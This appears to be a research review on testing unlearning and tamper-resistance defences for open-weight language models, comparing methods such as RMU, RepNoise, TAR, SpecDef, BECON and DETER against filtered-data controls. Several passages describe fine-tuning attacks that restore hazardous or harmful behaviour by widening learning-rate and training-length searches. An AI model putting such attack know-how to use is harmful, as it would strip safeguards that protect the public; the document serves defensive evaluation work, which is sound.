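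O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text. If so, a filtered model would be a poor control for an attack that restores such a tendency.

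### What filters take away

Filters also remove harmless knowledge. On the test set where the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", which appear in many ordinary biology and medical texts.

Shilov and colleagues measured this loss by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. It would need 7% less than its full training compute to match the weakly filtered model, and 67% less to match the strictly filtered one. Both filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered one at general subjects, because the training time freed by filtering went to those subjects.

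The control learns too quickly if the filter missed relevant documents, and too slowly if the filter removed background knowledge. These errors could cancel out, but an evaluator has no reason to expect them to.

Using both a loosely filtered and a strictly filtered control gives a more reliable answer. If the unlearned model relearns clearly faster than the loosely filtered control, documents the filter missed can't explain the result, since they would have helped the control. Lost background knowledge is also a less likely explanation, because the loose filter removed less of it. RMU failed this test in both studies that compared an unlearned model, pretrained on unfiltered data, with controls from several filters. If the unlearned model relearns faster than the strict control but no faster than the loose one, its advantage may come entirely from background knowledge.

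## When slow relearning means hindered learning

An unlearned model that relearns no faster than a filtered control may still have the knowledge, because relearning time depends both on how much a model still knows and on how readily it learns. Some defences mainly affect how readily it learns, so a model may keep all its old knowledge and still respond badly to fine-tuning. This is called *hindered learning*.

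### Knowledge and ease of learning

Suppose a normal never-trained model needs L steps to learn a set of facts. If another model has kept a fraction f of the knowledge but learns h times more slowly than normal, a rough estimate is

relearning time = h · (1 − f) · L,

which makes its savings 1 − h · (1 − f). With L = 400, four models might give these results:

| Knowledge | Learning | Steps to relearn | Savings | Held-out facts after the attack |
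|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters kept (f = 0.75) | Normal (h = 1) | 100 | 75% | Most come back |
| Three-quarters kept (f = 0.75) | Hindered (h = 4) | 400 | 0% | Come back only if the attack overcomes the hindrance |
| Absent (f = 0) | Normal (h = 1) | 400 | 0% | Stay at a never-trained model's level |
| Absent (f = 0) | Hindered (h = 4) | 1,600 | −300% | Stay at a never-trained model's level |

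Two of these models take 400 steps, although one has most of the knowledge and the other has none. Testing them on facts held out of fine-tuning can distinguish them, because a model can't recover facts it doesn't have. But if fine-tuning barely affects the hindered model, its held-out facts stay hidden too, and it looks like a model that never had them.

Losing knowledge can reduce savings to zero but no lower. A model that relearns much more slowly than a true never-trained model must therefore be a worse learner, at least under that attack.

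### Slower learning with the same answers

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, hindered learning without changing a model's answers. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges parts of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the enlargement. A model with two weights and the output u · v is enough to show why this disrupts training. A step with learning rate η changes the output by roughly

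−η · g · (u² + v²),

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. If u and v are both 1, the sum in brackets is 2. If u is 1,000 and v is 0.001, the output is still 1 but the sum is about a million, so a learning rate that suited the original weights makes the rewritten ones overshoot wildly. An attacker can lower the learning rate, but in a full network the weights that SpecDef did not enlarge would then hardly move.

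SpecDef was tested on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, already treated with an unlearning method called ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on WMDP biology above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a strong enough version of SpecDef, the model broke down after about 10 steps at all five learning rates, and its score ended at around 20%. Both versions of the model had the same knowledge, because SpecDef only rewrites the weights in a reversible way. Someone who saw only the second result could easily have thought that ELM had removed the knowledge.

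A model can be harder for some people to train than for others. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), the developer pretrains a sparse subset of the weights and keeps the list of those weights private. Anyone without the list has to update all the weights, which makes fine-tuning unstable. Authorised users can still fine-tune the model.

A better learning rate doesn't always solve the problem either. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) compares a locked model with the unlocked original at four learning rates. The locked model never reached the original's best loss, and the original reached the locked model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens.

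### RepNoise under a wider search

RepNoise is harder to interpret because its developers meant it to remove information as well as obstruct fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a model with the loss

L(harmless) + α · noise term − β · L(harmful).

The noise term pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. A Llama-2 chat model trained with this term was then fine-tuned on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. The harmfulness of its answers reached only 0.12 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the unprotected model.

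The protected model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the unprotected one did, so the hindrance was specific to harmful text. Evaluators who check a model's learning ability by teaching it new facts on an unrelated subject would therefore probably miss the hindrance caused by RepNoise. The new facts should resemble the forbidden material. For hazardous biology, they could describe invented viruses in the style of the papers in the forget set.

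Deeb and Roger applied their test on held-out facts to a RepNoise model provided by its developers. They split the data RepNoise had targeted into subsets with little overlap, fine-tuned the model on some, and tested it on others. They also tried a much wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they had for other unlearning methods. At the best settings, fine-tuning made the RepNoise model as accurate as the original model.

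This suggests that RepNoise had made the answers harder to bring out without removing them. But Deeb and Roger do not report results for a never-trained model on this test, so the conclusion depends on the subsets containing little information about one another.

The resistance can disappear abruptly. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a RepNoise model on harmful examples. It gave harmful answers to 9.6% of test prompts at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but to 54.5% at 10⁻⁴. Longer training also raised the share of harmful answers, from 15.7% after 20 passes over the data to 55.8% after 100. The highest learning rate in the original RepNoise paper's main experiment was 8 × 10⁻⁵, just below the rate at which the defence failed here, though the attacks also differed in other ways.

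TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, can also mislead an evaluator who ends an attack too early. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the loss of a TAR model stayed flat for the first 500 steps of a 1,000-step attack. After that, it varied between runs that differed only in the order of the training data.

The learning rate matters for knowledge tests too. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues couldn't bring models treated with RMU, RepNoise or TAR to 60% on WMDP biology within 510 steps. At five times that rate, the RMU and RepNoise models reached 60% in 40 steps and the TAR model in 126.

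Nguyen and colleagues also combined an unlearning method with their own defence, BECON, which flattens the loss on forbidden text around the released weights so that training steps there have small gradients. They fine-tuned two versions of Zephyr-7B on 60 samples from the WMDP biology forget set. Accuracy rose to 63% in the version unlearned with negative preference optimisation alone, but only to 36% in the version that also used BECON.

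Sixty samples could supply the answers to only a small share of the questions, so the model without BECON must have recovered much of its old knowledge. The model with BECON began with the same knowledge, and BECON's extra terms target the shape of the loss rather than the information in the weights, so much of that knowledge was probably still in its weights. A test on held-out facts, with a wide search over training settings, could check this.

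### DETER

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make medicine harder to learn for models trained on very little medical text. They removed the most medical pages, which made up 20% of the text, from a set of educational web pages and pretrained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages, so the models' only training on those pages was to predict them badly. This method, DETER, added about 2% to the compute.

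They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. For the largest models, the results were:

| Model | Starting loss above the unfiltered model's | Tokens needed | Relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.21 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 4.05 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 8.04 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

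For each model, they used the learning rate at which it learned fastest, and that rate was never at the edge of the range they tested. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the suppressed model's slowness.

If we treat the filtered model as the never-trained control, the suppressed model's savings are about −19, or −1,900%. A model can therefore be more resistant to relearning than one that was never trained on the knowledge. An unlearned model could relearn as slowly as the control, or more slowly, and still have the knowledge.

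The RepNoise paper includes an even more extreme control, a model with random weights. It started with no information, but after training on the 10,000 harmful examples it scored 0.82 to 0.86 for harmfulness, while the RepNoise model stayed near 0.12. If a model with no information learned so easily, removing information can't fully explain RepNoise's resistance. The measure is crude, though, since the random model may only have copied the style of the harmful text.

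The RMU result suggests that an intervention can slow relearning even when there is little knowledge to hide. RMU delayed relearning in the filtered model by only about one attack step (40,960 tokens), but the delay was similar at all four model sizes, between 34% and 47%, so it is probably real. RMU disrupts activations on medical text in general, including its grammar and ordinary words, and the attack has to repair that damage first.

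Applying the same unlearning method to the control corrects for this. Suppose an unfiltered model also needed 0.10 million tokens after RMU. Its savings would be zero compared with the filtered model, but 33% compared with a filtered model that had also gone through RMU.

### Other explanations for the DETER result

The suppressed model may have taken longer partly because it started with a much higher loss. But the RMU model also started far behind and caught up almost as quickly as the filtered one.

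Glarou and Jaggi also compared two kinds of suppressed model. One kept separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary training and suppression, and the other used shared averages. At 113 million parameters, the starting loss was 0.47 above the unfiltered model's with separate averages and 10.99 above it with shared ones. Relearning still took almost the same time, 1.66 and 1.62 times as long as after filtering alone. At 224 million parameters, the model that started 25.23 above the unfiltered one relearned faster than the model that started 8.11 above it. These are single runs, but they suggest that starting loss is a poor predictor of relearning time.

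The effect of medical knowledge that survived filtering is harder to rule out. The filter caught 99% of medical documents in a labelled test set, but the model could still learn from documents the filter missed and from medical remarks on other pages. If suppression erased that knowledge, the suppressed model may have been closer than the filtered model to one never trained on medicine. The filtered model's fast relearning would then partly reflect medical knowledge it already had.

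The evidence is mixed. A model of the same size, whose training data was filtered word by word instead of page by page, needed 0.23 million tokens to relearn, which suggests that more thorough filtering only doubles the relearning time. But in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing words made relearning almost nine times slower than removing pages did.

Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack to about 16 million tokens. By the end, the suppressed model's loss on the answers to medical questions had reached that of the word-filtered model. This is consistent with suppression having mainly removed leftover knowledge, but a temporary hindrance could produce the same result.

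It is unclear whether the suppressed model knows less or organises what it knows differently. An invented subject would give a cleaner test, because a filter could remove every document about it. If suppression still made the subject slower to learn, surviving knowledge of the subject could not explain the slowdown.

The attack may also have taught the models very little medicine. Among the 521-million-parameter models, the filtered model's loss on correct medical answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack. By the time the filtered model caught up on medical papers, this gap had grown to 1.54. It had become better at predicting papers but no better at answering medical questions. The suppressed model's gap narrowed substantially, from 5.33 to 2.32, but did not close. DETER therefore shows that suppression slows learning to predict medical papers, but not that it slows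 the learning of particular facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with suppression, in much larger models. They added circuit breaking and latent adversarial training to a strongly filtered model; the latter trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations. They describe the resulting model as having state-of-the-art resistance to tampering. Unlike DETER, it received its extra safeguards after pretraining.

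### Whether the cause matters to a defender

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 training steps to get hazardous answers from either of two models, one that lacks the knowledge and one that has it but learns slowly. A defender could reasonably call the two equally safe. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues define a successful defence as one that takes more training steps than the attacker can run, whatever the reason. Deeb and Roger also accept that removing information is more than safety strictly requires.

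This argument works best when nobody is trying to defeat the defence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish *safety*, which concerns accidents, from *security*, which concerns adversaries. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has no reason to look for settings that restore hazardous knowledge, so hindered learning may be enough to prevent an accident.

It may also be enough when a company offers fine-tuning as a service and chooses the training settings itself. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 customer examples, a fifth of them harmful. Without a special defence, the customised model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test prompts, compared with 3.7% with BECON.

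For open-weight models, the cause matters much more. The best attack that evaluators have tried takes 10,000 steps, but the RepNoise results show how far that number can fall when the settings change. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that slow training, with an amount of work that grows in proportion to the model's size. They conclude that such defences can't guarantee security against well-resourced attackers. Anyone who succeeds can also publish the repaired weights, so that others can skip the training.

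Removing the hindrance also helps the attacker much less if the knowledge was absent, because the attacker still has to find text that contains it.

Knowledge that is still in the weights may also come out without any fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues found that RepNoise did not change how safe their model was when they questioned it without further training. We therefore can't assume that a defense that slows an attacker's fine-tuning will also protect against jailbreaks.

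Hindered learning can also affect legitimate users. SpecDef obstructs training on every subject, and with BECON, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems reached 16.0% accuracy instead of 18.2%. A developer who releases an open-weight model so that others can adapt it may not want to make that harder.

The size of the delay matters as well as its cause. DETER increased the text needed for relearning 20-fold, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, or 51 training steps, which would hardly stop a determined attacker.
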